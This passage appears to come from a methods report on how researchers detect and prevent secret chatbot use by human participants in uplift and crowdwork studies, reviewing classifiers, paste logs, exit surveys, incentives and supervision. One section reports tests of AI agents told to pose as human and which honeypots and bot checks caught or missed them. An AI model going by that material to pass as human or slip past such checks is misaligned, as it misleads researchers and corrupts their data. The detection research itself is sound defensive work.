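The risk of secret use depends on the experiment's format. Writing a persuasive paragraph at home is much like writing the medical summaries of 2023, for which about a third of crowdworkers seem to have used a chatbot. In a live typed conversation, the persuader has less time but can still paste the other person's messages into a chatbot and send back its replies. Using a chatbot unnoticed is much harder in a face-to-face conversation.

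Researchers who recruit professional debaters or campaigners also have to decide whether to ban chatbots during preparation. These professionals may take more pride in their own skill, but they may also routinely prepare with chatbots. If a ban covers only the conversation itself, a debater could arrive with arguments that a chatbot wrote the day before.

Persuasion experiments often need far fewer writers than readers, which makes the amount of contamination less predictable. If each writer has a 30% chance of using a chatbot, a study with 20 writers would have six chatbot users on average, but could have as few as two or as many as ten. In the example above, the measured advantage of AI would be 2.7 points with two chatbot users and 1.5 with ten. Recruiting thousands more readers would make the estimate look more precise without reducing this uncertainty, because they would all read the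 same 20 arguments.

Selecting the best human arguments can make the problem worse. Suppose researchers collect 100 arguments, 30 of them secretly written by chatbots, and keep only the most convincing ones to give people a fair chance against AI. If a chatbot's argument is twice as likely to be kept as a person's, chatbots will have written about 46% of the "human" arguments that readers see.

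## How can researchers detect secret use?

Researchers can catch much careless chatbot use, mainly by recording when participants paste text. They have no reliable way to catch someone who reads a chatbot's answer on a phone and then types or selects it. Every method flags some honest people, and when secret use is rare, honest people can make up half or more of those flagged. The methods are therefore better at estimating how common secret use is than at identifying who used a chatbot.

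Some checks are designed to detect people who consult a chatbot, and others to detect AI agents that complete the whole study. Prolific's help page for researchers, *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study?*, calls it "AI-assisted participation" when real people get help from AI. Agents often leave technical traces in the browser, but a person who consults a chatbot uses a normal browser and moves the mouse normally. A check that catches agents very well can therefore be useless for detecting a control participant who uses ChatGPT on a phone.

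### Classifiers of AI-written text

A classifier labels an answer based on its wording alone. In the 2023 summarising studies, the researchers' own classifiers did much better on test texts than the commercial detector GPTZero. OpenAI's classifier was also weak at the time, identifying 26% of LLM-written texts, according to Veselovsky and colleagues.

Good results on test texts don't guarantee that a classifier picks out the right people. In tests, the classifier that Veselovsky and Ribeiro used on Prolific found more than 96.5% of the machine-written texts, and more than 99% of the texts it flagged were machine-written. But GPTZero gave a different result for about 14.5% of the summaries in their second experiment, so the choice of detector determined whether roughly 100 of the 720 participants were flagged.

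Detectors are usually tested on text written entirely by a person or entirely by a machine, whereas a participant may rewrite a chatbot's reply or ask it to polish a draft. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* reviews research suggesting that detectors do much worse on paraphrased text and unfamiliar kinds of writing, and even worse on text that a person and a chatbot wrote together. Short answers are also hard to classify. Few researchers seem to trust these tools. Of the 44 in the survey who had noticed LLM-generated answers, only five had used an automated detector, while 28 had relied on an AI-like writing style.

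Human readers can detect chatbot use fairly well for now. Xu and Malkin had two people independently rate each participant's answers in their drone survey. Pasting records or the participant's own admission supported 80% of the raters' suspicions, but the raters did not suspect 11 participants whom those signs had flagged. Some unusual questions helped. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected chatbot users named a scientist or technologist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with one person among all the others. These chatbot preferences will probably change as companies release new models.

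Classifiers can't detect chatbot use in multiple-choice answers, ratings, sliders or numbers, because the response looks the same whether a person or a chatbot chose it. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) identified 7,100 Prolific submissions in which people had used ChatGPT. In 52.6% of them, ChatGPT had helped with a choice, a rating or an exact answer.

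### Keystrokes, pasting and tab switches

A script on the study's web page can record every key press, copy and paste, and every time the participant leaves the page. Pasting is the most useful sign, and the pasted text sometimes shows where it came from. One of Xu and Malkin's participants pasted in "Ask ChatGPT", which comes from a pop-up on ChatGPT's website, and deleted it before submitting the answer. Veselovsky and Ribeiro's team looked for four blank lines that ChatGPT's website added when people copied a reply in a certain way.

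Rules based on pasting have to allow for innocent habits, such as drafting answers in another program, but rules that require frequent pasting miss occasional chatbot use. One of Xu and Malkin's rules flagged people who pasted at least once for every open-ended question. But 40% of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved a single exchange with ChatGPT. Xu and Malkin's rule would miss someone who asks for help with one hard question out of ten, though a rule applied to each answer separately might catch them.

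Tab switching is a weaker sign, because people leave a page for many reasons. When Xu and Malkin flagged everyone who switched tabs at least as often as there were open-ended questions, they correctly classified 79.9% of participants. Flagging nobody would have correctly classified about 77%, because only 46 of the 199 participants were suspected users. Mouse clicks did not help identify suspected users, who averaged 71.8 clicks, compared with 69.1 for the rest. Xu and Malkin never learned for certain who had used a chatbot, so they judged both measures against their other signs of use.

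Most of these logs can't detect chatbot use on a second device. A participant who asks a chatbot on a phone never leaves the study page, and if they type the reply themselves, the script records normal typing. Multiple-choice questions don't require typing at all. *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (2026) reports an online economic game experiment in which the researchers disabled text selection, copying and pasting on every page. They acknowledged that detecting someone who asks a chatbot for advice on a second device is much more complicated.

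Typing patterns may help reveal secret use. A person who copies from a phone probably pauses and corrects less than one who is composing, and Xu and Malkin suggest comparing typing rhythms and counting backspaces, though they did not test this. Missing keystroke data can also be informative. When Xu and Malkin blocked pasting on Mechanical Turk, 13.7% of responses arrived without any keystroke data, while no responses to the other versions of the survey lacked it. Some participants had apparently interfered with the script.

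### Screen recordings and network logs

Screen recordings can reveal a chatbot in another tab or program, but not one on a phone. Reviewers may also overlook a few seconds of chatbot use in hours of video. Researchers could measure how often this happens by mixing in recordings with known chatbot use and counting how many the reviewers catch. Xu and Malkin consider compulsory recording a last resort, because it is intrusive and people can still get around it.

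Network logs list the websites and services that a device contacts. They are most useful when researchers supply the equipment, as Hong and colleagues did in their biology laboratory. They work equally well for written and multiple-choice answers, but they don't cover a private phone on a mobile connection or anything participants do at home between sessions. The logs of a study's own chatbot record only the use of that chatbot.

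The best record of chatbot use is the participant's own chatbot account, which normally includes conversations from both phone and computer. Sehgal and colleagues drew on chat histories that 767 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly had donated in an unrelated earlier study. They later asked these people for their Prolific records too, and 425 agreed. For the 408 with usable data, the researchers looked for conversations that took place during a Prolific study and had a language model judge whether ChatGPT had helped with the answers. Its judgements agreed well, though not perfectly, with those of human readers on 100 submissions.

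ChatGPT had helped with 1.00% of 712,930 submissions, far below the 8 or 9% estimated from keystroke records for particular surveys. The figure is an average over more than 127,000 studies, many of which probably gave people little reason to ask for help. It excludes other chatbots, although 76.5% of the donors said they used another AI service more than once a month. It also includes help that studies allowed. Assistance was more common in longer and better-paid studies, so the rate in a demanding uplift trial is probably higher than 1%.

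These donors had no reason to hide anything, because they donated their chat histories months before anyone asked about Prolific. Researchers who asked control participants for their histories at the end of a trial would get less complete evidence, because participants could delete conversations, use another service or refuse.

### Asking participants

An exit survey is the cheapest way to look for secret use, and it can reveal chatbot use on phones, on multiple-choice questions and at home. But it works only if people admit what they did, so researchers often promise not to penalize them for it. Veselovsky and Ribeiro's team told participants that they would still be paid, "even if we said we would be monitoring AI-use", and that their answers would not harm their Prolific accounts.

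Despite the promise, only about a third of the people with strong traces of ChatGPT use admitted it, so an exit survey can miss many users. But it can also find users whom other methods miss. Another 31 people admitted using ChatGPT even though neither the classifier nor the other signs had flagged them.

A ban may make people less willing to admit using AI. Among workers who faced no restrictions, 15.8% admitted using it, compared with a classifier estimate of 27.6%. Among those whom the researchers had directly asked not to use it, only 3.0% admitted it, although the classifier estimate was still 24.0%. Each group had only about 80 people, and the contrast is weaker when averaged over the whole experiment, which also tested obstacles such as blocked pasting. On average, about 10% admitted use when there was no request and 6% did after a direct request, while the classifier estimates were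 24% and 19%. Control participants in an uplift trial are always under a ban, so researchers should treat the share who admit use as a minimum.

A list experiment is meant to make it safer to admit AI use by hiding each person's answer. Everyone reads a list of harmless statements and reports only how many are true for them. Some people's lists also include a sensitive statement, such as having used AI to help complete a study. If the average count is 1.50 without that statement and 1.64 with it, presumably about 14% of people have used AI this way, but nobody can tell which ones.

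Sehgal and colleagues tried both approaches in July 2026 with 2,500 Prolific workers. When asked directly, 11.3% said they had used AI to help with a Prolific study at some point. The list experiment gave an estimate of 14.2%, and the difference could easily be chance. The chat histories suggest that many people don't answer the direct question honestly, even though the similarity of the two results might suggest that they do. Among the donors, 68.4% had used ChatGPT to help with a study at least once. About 63% of the survey's participants also used ChatGPT weekly, so if they behaved like the donors, at least 43% of the whole sample should have said yes.

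The gap probably exaggerates the amount of lying. People may forget a single question they asked ChatGPT two years ago, or not think of it as help. The donors had also made an average of about 1,750 submissions each, so one misclassified conversation was enough to count someone as a user. Even so, the survey's rate was evidently still far below the rate in the chat histories, although the survey concealed individual answers.

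### Hidden page elements

A honeypot is a part of a web page that people can't see but software can read, such as an invisible checkbox or a hidden instruction to include a certain word. A respondent that ticks the box or follows the instruction is probably software. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) tested honeypots and several other checks on nine AI agents. Each agent was told to pose as a human and completed the same survey 40 times in January and February 2026. Three agents consisted entirely of free, openly available software, two combined a free framework with a company's model, and four were commercial products.

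| Check | Free agents | Mixed agents | Commercial agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction in a clipped part of the page | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Invisible checkbox | 50 to 70% | 80 to 95% | 3 to 100% |
| reCAPTCHA v3, Google's score for suspicious traffic | 8 to 30% | 0% | 0 to 100% |
| Log of attempted pasting | 0% | 0% | 100% for two agents, 0% for two |
| Question about AI use | 0% | 0 to 40% | 0 to 8% |
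| Cloudflare, a service that looks for automated traffic | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each percentage is the share of runs in which the check caught the agent. Every agent failed at least one check, but no check caught all nine reliably. The invisible checkbox caught each agent at least once, but it caught one commercial agent in only 3% of its runs. Written answers separated agents from people best. Rilla and colleagues compared the agents' free text with that of 3,242 human participants and found that every agent differed from the human average much more in what it wrote than in its timing or ratings. Agents may be more likely to disclose that they are AI when nobody tells them to pose as human. In Xu and Malkin's tests, the agent from the AI company Perplexity identified itself as an AI in 27 of the 28 surveys it completed.

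Honeypots do little to detect a person who consults a chatbot, because that person doesn't see the hidden text. The text could reach a chatbot if the participant copied the whole page, but in their earlier paper, Rilla and colleagues recommend making hidden text impossible to select so that real participants don't copy it by accident. They also warn that some browsers may display a page differently than intended, which could get honest people excluded.

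Other tests use tasks that are hard for software. *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025) reports that 181 of 182 managers recruited through Prolific could read a number hidden in a moving image. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a study by Çelebi, Exley and colleagues in which 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video check, compared with 17% of 240 runs by AI agents. Real people seldom fail these tests, so a control participant using a chatbot on a phone would pass them too.

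### Unusual speed and accuracy

Researchers can look for answers submitted faster than a person could produce them. Veselovsky and Ribeiro's team assumed that nobody reads faster than 400 words a minute or types faster than 80. At those speeds, reading a 400-word abstract takes one minute and typing a 100-word summary takes 75 seconds, so a summary submitted in under two and a quarter minutes is suspect. The team chose these extreme limits to avoid accusing quick workers. This rule and the check for blank lines from ChatGPT's website together flagged 10.9% of the unrestricted group, compared with the classifier's estimate of 27.6%.

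Less extreme speeds are poor evidence. In the journal version of the study, Veselovsky and Ribeiro report that people who admitted using LLMs took 21.9% less time than the others, but they found no significant difference among participants who faced obstacles such as blocked pasting. Xu and Malkin's suspected users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, though this difference could be due to chance. Unusual speed is still one of the most common signs researchers rely on. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, 28 of the 44 researchers who had noticed LLM-generated answers mentioned it.

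When participants get multiple-choice answers from a chatbot on a second device, unusual accuracy is one of the few signs researchers can look for. It works best when the questions are so hard that an unaided participant would be very unlikely to do well. Otherwise researchers can't distinguish a chatbot user from a talented person, as Bowman and colleagues found with their two exceptional scorers in 2022. A chatbot user who scores about average won't stand out. Removing high scorers also lowers the control group's average, so researchers risk creating the uplift they are trying to measure.

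### How many flagged people are really users?

A researcher who wants to exclude or confront someone needs to know how likely it is that a flagged person used a chatbot. This depends on how common chatbot use is, as well as on the method's error rates. Take a method that flags 90% of users and 5% of non-users, and apply it to 1,000 people:

| Share who used a chatbot | Users flagged | Non-users flagged | Share of flagged people who are users |
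|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 270 | 35 | 89% |
| 9% | 81 | 45.5 | 64% |
| 5% | 45 | 47.5 | 49% |
| 1% | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |

The method is equally accurate in every row, but its flags are less reliable when fewer participants use a chatbot. When 30% of participants use one, 270 of the 305 people flagged are users, or 89%. When 5% do, the 950 honest people produce slightly more flags than the 50 users, so just under half of the people flagged are users. The correction formula for population shares can still give a sensible estimate for the group, but it can't make the individual flags more reliable.

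Requiring two signs helps if the signs are independent. In the 5% row, a second method with the same error rates would confirm about 40 of the 45 flagged users and only two or three of the 47.5 flagged non-users, so about 94% of the people flagged twice would be users. In practice, the signs often occur together. Someone who drafts answers in another program both pastes and switches windows, so the second sign adds little evidence. Flagging anyone who fails any one of several checks produces more false alarms. With seven independent checks that each flag 2% of honest people, about 13% of honest people would fail at least one.

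### The platforms' own checks

Prolific offers researchers two automatic checks on participants. One looks for signs of LLM use, such as pasting and switching tabs, on free-text questions only. The other, launched in February 2026, looks for agents and bots on all types of question. Prolific tested both checks itself and reports that the bot check detected all five agents it was tried on.

Prolific reports a precision of 98.7% and a false positive rate of 0.6% for the LLM check. Neither figure measures how many chatbot users the check misses. The precision also depends on the share of people in the test who used chatbots. Out of every 1,000 flags, 987 would be correct and 13 false. If those 13 are 0.6% of the honest people, there were about 2,170 honest people, so users made up at least 31% of the test, assuming both figures come from the same one. With the same false positive rate and a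 sensitivity of 90%, the precision would fall to about 89% in a study where 5% of people use chatbots, and to 60% where 1% do. Prolific's page for participants calls the 98.7% "accuracy", which is a different measure.

Data from Sehgal and colleagues, who are independent of the company, give a better idea of what the LLM check could miss. Only 57.5% of the assisted submissions included help with free text, so even a perfect check of free-text answers would have missed the other 42.5%.

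They also found that researchers paid for 99.6% of assisted submissions, about the same rate as for other submissions. Sixty of the assisted submissions with a payment decision came from studies whose instructions explicitly prohibited AI, and researchers paid for all 60. Some researchers may have noticed and paid anyway, but their approval is not evidence that a participant worked alone.

A platform has an advantage over any individual researcher because it sees the same people in many studies. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, 5% of workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. When use is rare, a single flag is weak evidence, but repeated flags from unrelated studies are much harder to explain by chance. The researchers recommend that platforms combine such signals for each worker.

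### Several checks in one study

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, July 2026), a study of chatbot ratings, shows how researchers can combine these methods. In the study, 162 people recruited through Prolific completed three tasks with a chatbot after reading a description of its abilities. Some read an accurate description, while others read one that made the chatbot sound better or worse than it was. Everyone was supposed to use the supplied chatbot, so the study lacked a no-AI control group, and its checks looked for automated or careless participation.

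Each task page contained a honeypot button that people could not see. The pages also contained hidden keywords. Software that read the whole page might repeat these to the chatbot, so the researchers later searched the conversations for them. A script looked for known signs of an automated browser, and the surveys included three attention checks. The researchers then read every conversation, without knowing which description the participant had seen and before analysing any results.

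Morabito and colleagues removed and replaced ten participants. Six used the chatbot for unrelated things, such as trivia questions, and four made too little effort, for example by sending only one or two messages in at least two tasks. They list nobody as removed for automation or forbidden AI use, so the removals don't measure how common secret use was or how well the hidden elements worked.

The blind review is the part most worth copying. Deciding whether someone broke the rules takes judgment, and a researcher who knows a participant's condition or score may be stricter with people whose results are inconvenient. In an uplift trial, the treatment arm's work may visibly involve AI, so reviewers can't always be blind to the arm. But they can judge the control participants' logs without seeing how well those participants did.

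### Privacy and false accusations

The most informative records are also the most intrusive. Keystroke logs include sentences that participants typed and then deleted. A screen recording may capture private messages, and a chat history can contain years of questions about health or money. Xu and Malkin disclosed in their consent form that they would record internet addresses, typing, clicks and mouse movements, and they advise other researchers to disclose any such logging. They also note that some researchers may prefer not to collect data they don't need. According to WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide*, checks based on internet addresses need careful review under EU data protection rules. Prolific's checks are less intrusive because, the company says, they analyse behaviour without reading the answers.

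False accusations can cost participants money. Of the 44 researchers in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* who had noticed LLM-generated answers, 17 rejected submissions, 17 blocked workers, and seven withheld payment. If researchers rejected everyone flagged in the 5% example above, they would refuse to pay about 48 honest people and 45 chatbot users. Wrongful rejections can also keep honest workers out of later studies. Xu and Malkin, like many researchers, admitted only workers with an approval rate above 98%, and three wrongful rejections out of 100 submissions would lower an honest worker's rate to 97%.

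Accused workers have some recourse, but it depends largely on the researcher. Prolific describes a flag as "a signal for the researcher to review, not a decision" and tells participants who were rejected in error to message the researcher. Prolific may also temporarily bar people from taking studies, and its support team can't lift or shorten the restriction.

Researchers can avoid much of this harm by paying everyone and deciding separately whose data to analyse. Xu and Malkin did this, so they could truthfully promise participants that admitting chatbot use would not affect their payment. The drawback is that people who break the rules still get paid. Paying everyone is probably still fairer when half of the people a detection method flags have followed the rules.

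## What prevents secret use, and what does prevention cost?

Researchers can cheaply reduce secret chatbot use by asking people to abstain and making a chatbot less convenient to use. In an experiment with 720 crowdworkers, these steps together cut estimated use from about 28% to 16%. Getting much closer to zero usually takes supervision and locked-down equipment, which make a study smaller, more expensive and less like ordinary work. A bonus for good results encourages effort but also gives control participants a reason to cheat. Researchers have published very little evidence on whether pledges, warnings or penalties work.

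### Nine versions of the same task

On 23 July 2023, Veselovsky and Ribeiro's team repeated their summarising task with 720 Prolific workers paid £10 an hour. They randomly assigned each worker to one of nine versions of the task, each of which combined one of three sets of instructions with one of three levels of inconvenience.

Some workers read only that the researchers expected good summaries and would inspect some of them. Others were asked indirectly, through a request to write the summary "in your own words". A third group was told directly not to use ChatGPT or other AI models, "as we will be monitoring to see if you use those tools". Within each group, some workers could copy and paste as usual, some saw the abstract as an image so they couldn't copy its text, and some used a page with copying and pasting disabled.

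The table gives the estimated share of workers who used an LLM, with 95% confidence intervals. The team calculated each estimate by averaging their classifier's probabilities.

| Instructions | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% (21.0 to 34.6) | 21.5% (16.0 to 27.4) | 24.1% (18.3 to 30.4) |
| Indirect request | 28.5% (21.7 to 35.8) | 19.8% (14.2 to 25.8) | 19.3% (14.6 to 24.5) |
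| Direct request | 24.0% (18.6 to 29.6) | 15.9% (11.9 to 20.3) | 15.8% (11.8 to 20.4) |

Combining the direct request with either obstacle reduced estimated use from 27.6% to just under 16%. That is a fall of about 43%, which the paper describes as nearly half.

On its own, the direct request lowered the estimate only to 24.0%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Its effect is clearer across the whole table, where workers who received it averaged 5.8 percentage points less use than those who received no request. Showing the abstract as an image lowered use by an average of 7.6 points, and disabling copying and pasting lowered it by 7.0. These three reductions were statistically significant, but the indirect request's reduction of about 2 points was not. The direct request also included a warning about monitoring, so the experiment can't show whether workers responded to the request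 or the warning.

Even a partial reduction in secret use is valuable in an uplift study. If AI helps everyone equally, the measured effect is 72% of the true effect when 27.6% of the control group secretly uses AI, and 84% when 15.9% does. To make up for the lost power, researchers would need about 1.9 times as many participants in the first case and 1.4 times as many in the second.

The true reduction could be smaller or larger than the classifier suggests. Workers who could not paste had to retype a chatbot's reply and may have reworded it, making it harder to detect. But an average of probabilities rarely falls to zero even when nobody has used a chatbot, so some of the remaining 16% may not reflect actual use. The team's stricter signs of ChatGPT use flagged 10.9% of unrestricted workers and nobody in the group that received a direct request and could not paste. However, one of those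 signs was a trace in pasted text, which could not appear when pasting was disabled.

Veselovsky and Ribeiro found that workers who often used LLMs in daily life were 18.7% more likely to use one for the task. Knowing that researchers had studied AI use by crowdworkers made no significant difference. A trial could exclude frequent users before assigning people to arms, but its result would then apply only to people who seldom use chatbots.

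### Effects on the summaries

The same experiment shows a trade-off in discouraging chatbots. The summaries that the classifier labelled as machine-written were better by one measure but more alike.

The team measured similarity by comparing summaries of the same abstract and finding the longest series of words that two summaries shared in the same order. Similarity averaged 45.6% for summaries labelled as machine-written and 27.1% for those labelled as human. This difference matters most when researchers want to know how widely people's answers vary, because a few chatbot users might make a group's ideas look less diverse while barely changing its average score.

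The team measured each summary's quality by how many of the abstract's important keywords it kept, such as those describing a medical study's participants, treatment and results. Summaries labelled as machine-written kept 40.1% of them, compared with 31.2% for the others. An earlier study had found that this measure agreed closely with people's judgements.

The obstacles had no significant effect on sameness or quality. Directly asking workers not to use AI did not affect sameness either, but it reduced keyword retention by 5.8%. The reduction was similar among summaries that the classifier labelled as human, so a loss of chatbot help probably doesn't explain it. Veselovsky and Ribeiro suggest that the request made workers reluctant to reuse phrases from the abstract. Careful rewording may drop a keyword without making a summary worse, so the real loss of quality may be smaller than the drop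 in keywords suggests.

This side effect could bias an uplift study. Only the control arm receives the ban, so if the ban makes honest people perform worse, the measured benefit of AI will be too large. Secret chatbot use normally makes it too small. Researchers can reduce the risk by telling control participants exactly what is allowed, such as quoting the source or using a spellchecker, and by giving both arms the same notice about monitoring.

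### Obstacles that stop working

Technical obstacles can quickly become outdated. Showing the abstract as an image worked in July 2023, but OpenAI announced that September that ChatGPT could read images. A participant can now upload a screenshot of the question. Veselovsky and Ribeiro note that some newer tools let people call up an LLM by selecting text, without copying anything.

Disabling copying and pasting makes chatbots less convenient to use, but it also removes evidence that researchers can use to detect them. Xu and Malkin tested this measure in 2025 with 51 participants on Mechanical Turk and estimated that at least 27.5% used an LLM. In the ordinary version of the survey, they had flagged 83.7% of Mechanical Turk participants for LLM use. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the rules used to flag participants in the ordinary version relied mainly on pasting, and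 the researchers had to judge the other group by hand.

The answers did not improve. About 29% of participants gave poor answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question or "traffic jam" to a question about data policies. Some people had apparently stopped using a chatbot but still didn't do the work. Xu and Malkin therefore recommend leaving pasting enabled. They suspect that blocking it would work better with participants who are trying to answer properly, but think milder measures may be enough for them.

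CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors, do little to prevent contamination. As Prolific points out, a real person can solve the puzzle and then use AI to answer the questions.

### What uplift researchers recommend

Crowdwork experiments test measures that a researcher can add to a web page. For longer trials, the main source of advice is an interview study by Paskov and colleagues. They approached 53 people with experience running uplift studies and interviewed 16 of them in July and August 2025. Seven worked at independent research institutions, six at universities, and one each at a government body, an AI company and another organisation. Fourteen were in the United States. Ten had worked on only one uplift study, which reflects how new the field is.

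The interviews lasted 30 to 70 minutes, and two researchers independently analysed each transcript for recurring themes. Three of the 16 studies discussed were not expected to be published, for security or commercial reasons, so the interviews include some experience that the published literature lacks.

The experts suggested several ways to deal with contamination and spillover:

- monitoring the control arm's LLM use and removing people who break the rules
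- giving participants restricted Chromebooks, or blocking AI sites on the network
- keeping the arms apart by scheduling them at different times or recruiting from scattered places
- offering an "amnesty" after the study, in which participants can admit violations without penalty
- designing incentives that encourage compliance

Keeping the trial arms apart reduces spillover and may stop control participants from hearing how useful the AI is, but it doesn't prevent anyone from opening a public chatbot. Restricted laptops and site blocking help prevent chatbot use during a session, as in the laboratory trial that blocked AI tools on its devices and network, but they don't stop participants from using their own phones at home. An amnesty doesn't prevent secret use by itself, and it may make cheating feel safer if participants know about it in advance. Removing rule-breakers can undo the balance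 between the arms that random assignment created.

Several experts stressed using incentives rather than relying on monitoring alone. That is sensible for long trials, where nobody can watch participants all the time. Paskov and colleagues collected these proposals but did not test them, so their study can't show how much contamination each measure would prevent. They describe the proposed solutions as early attempts with their own drawbacks.

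### Bonuses reward effort and cheating

Researchers commonly pay participants for good results to make an experiment more like real life, where mistakes have consequences. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of research on how people make decisions with AI, found that 36 of 97 papers mentioned using or varying incentives for a particular purpose, and in most of those 36 the purpose was realism.

A bonus for doing well gives control participants a reason to concentrate, but it also gives them a reason to use a chatbot secretly. Paskov and colleagues describe this as a fundamental trade-off and add that contamination may be less of a problem when participants have little to gain from doing well.

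Suppose 10% of people complete a task alone, 30% complete it with a chatbot, and success earns a $15 bonus. An honest participant would earn an average of $1.50 from the bonus, and a secret chatbot user would earn $4.50. If researchers cancel the bonus of anyone they catch, they would have to catch two thirds of the cheaters to remove the financial incentive to cheat. The chance of catching someone who uses a chatbot on a phone is probably far lower. A bigger penalty would deter more people, but it would also do more harm to honest participants who are wrongly flagged.

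A fixed fee per task removes the reward for a better answer but leaves a reward for speed. Xu and Malkin paid $1.25 for a five-minute survey, or $15 an hour. Someone who used a chatbot to finish in half the time would earn $30 an hour. Hourly pay removes this motive too, because finishing early earns nothing extra. In the biology trial by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, most of the novices who answered written questions were paid by the hour.

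With flat hourly pay, however, participants also have no financial reason to try hard. A bored control participant may give up on a difficult problem that a motivated person would solve. This limits what researchers can conclude from misuse studies, where students or professionals stand in for attackers. An attacker who badly wants to succeed may persist far longer than a student on an hourly wage. Paskov and colleagues warn that the results depend partly on how well a study's incentives reproduce the behaviour of the people it is meant to represent.

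*ChatBench* (2025), a study of how people answer test questions alone and with a chatbot, compared a pilot that paid a bonus with one that didn't. The researchers worried that a bonus would lead participants to look up answers on Google or ChatGPT. Average accuracy was higher with the bonus in 19 of 27 combinations of question set, AI model and way of answering, but the improvements were small. The researchers saw no evidence of cheating and kept the bonus.

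The study's best evidence is that in 63 of 66 cases where participants answered wrong alone and right with the chatbot, the new answer matched the one the supplied chatbot had given. This suggests that participants used the supplied chatbot when they were allowed to. It doesn't show that they worked unaided when they were supposed to, which is when secret use would contaminate the results. A small rise in unaided accuracy could come from greater effort or from occasional cheating.

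Another approach combines a bonus with an obstacle. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025), an online experiment on whether programmers adopt AI-written code, offered £2.60 plus a £1 bonus for high-quality work. It also required participants to keep the survey in full-screen mode, so that they would judge only the AI-written code supplied and not seek other help online. This makes it harder to switch to a chatbot on the same computer, but participants can still use a phone.

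### Pledges, warnings and penalties

Researchers have run very few experiments on whether promises, threats or different payment schemes reduce secret chatbot use. Most advice on preventing it is based on earlier research into honesty or on small tests.

Xu and Malkin tested a request combined with a promise. Before the survey, they told 50 Prolific participants that they needed "real opinions of real people" and asked them to agree to complete it without AI. None showed signs of AI use, compared with four of the 50 who took the ordinary version. The drop from 8% to 0% was not statistically significant. Even to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of secret use, from 8% to 4%, a study would need about 550 people per group. All 50 in the test group saw both the request and the promise, so the result also can't show whether the promise added anything.

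Such a request may also stop some AI agents from completing a survey. When Xu and Malkin tried commercial agents on their surveys in February 2026, Anthropic's Claude completed the ordinary version in 17 of 30 attempts and the version with the request in none. Perplexity's agent went from 21 completions to seven. These agents took the whole survey, whereas a person who asks a chatbot about one question at a time may never show it the request.

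Rilla and colleagues also recommend an explicit ban and an active confirmation from each participant, but they warn that this may suggest that cheating is widespread and discourage people who care about a fair study. The wording may also matter, since the effect of an honesty oath depends a lot on how it is phrased, according to Scientific American's *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior*. That finding concerns honesty in general, and a participant may not consider it dishonest to ask ChatGPT for a hint. A pledge that names chatbots and mentions phones makes such use harder to excuse.

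CloudResearch's *Are Large Language Models a Large Research Problem?* describes a test that compares the effects of a ban and a threat. The company gave the same survey to three groups on its Connect platform. One received no instruction about AI, another was told not to use it, and the third was warned that the researchers would reject AI-assisted answers. CloudResearch acknowledges that estimates from such a test depend on detecting ChatGPT use accurately. A threat might make people hide their chatbot use better, which the researchers could mistake for greater honesty. *Detecting AI-Generated Text in Online Survey Responses*, a registered experiment, also varies what participants read about AI tools before a creative writing task. It compares the AI use they report with the results of text detection.

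*Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets* (Kuruvila, Naidu and Song, 2026) is an ongoing registered experiment with about 3,000 Prolific participants, due to run until the end of 2026. It randomly varies base pay (high or low), the bonus (none, low or high), whether there are technical measures against AI use, and whether there is a moral appeal with a financial penalty. The tasks include probability questions, summaries and data labelling.

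If the groups are equal, about 1,500 Prolific participants would face the appeal and penalty and 1,500 would not, which should be enough to detect a fall in secret use from 9% to about 6%. The design can also show whether bonuses increase chatbot use, which would measure the trade-off that Paskov and colleagues describe. But participants get the moral appeal and the penalty together, so the experiment can't show which one works. Kuruvila and colleagues also plan to invite participants back for a follow-up survey, which may show whether strict measures drive people away.

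*Economic Incentives, Artificial Intelligence, and Labor Productivity* (Chen, Han and Yi, 2026) varies payment schemes and the price of AI in a laboratory, but it studies AI use that the rules permit, so it doesn't help show what prevents secret use.

### Remote studies and supervised rooms

Supervision is the most direct way to enforce a ban, but it affects almost everything else about a study. The table compares three settings.

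| | Unsupervised online | Online with screen recording or a locked browser | Supervised room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per person | Low | Moderate, because staff must review recordings or fix technical problems | High, because of rooms, equipment and supervisors |
| Sample size | Thousands are possible | Smaller if people refuse the intrusion | Usually dozens or hundreds |
| Length | Minutes to weeks | Minutes to weeks, with more to review | Hours are easy, weeks are difficult |
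| Realism | People use their own computers in familiar surroundings | Similar, but people know that someone may be watching | Unfamiliar surroundings and limited tools |
| Main remaining risk | Any chatbot on any device | A phone | Use between sessions |

Researchers can estimate whether supervision is worthwhile by comparing its price with the cost of the extra participants needed to offset contamination. If AI helps everyone equally, a trial that would need 200 people without contamination needs about 408 with 30% contamination. At £20 per remote participant, the larger trial costs £8,160. For the same money, a supervised trial of 200 people with no contamination could spend up to about £41 per person. If contamination in the remote trial were 9%, the limit would be about £24.

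Supervision often costs more than recruiting extra participants, so a remote study is usually the cheaper way to find out whether an effect exists. But extra participants don't correct the estimate of the effect's size. That error matters more in a misuse study than in a test of a writing tool, so researchers have a stronger reason to pay for supervision in a misuse study.

Supervisors can easily watch a one-hour task, but participants in a project that lasts for weeks can ask a chatbot in the evenings, even if every session takes place in a locked-down room. Xu and Malkin found that doubling a five-minute survey to ten minutes did not increase suspected chatbot use, but they expect that even well-intentioned people would be tempted during very long surveys. Paskov and colleagues note that long, careful studies may also take months or years from design to completion, by which time both the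 AI system and the question may have changed.

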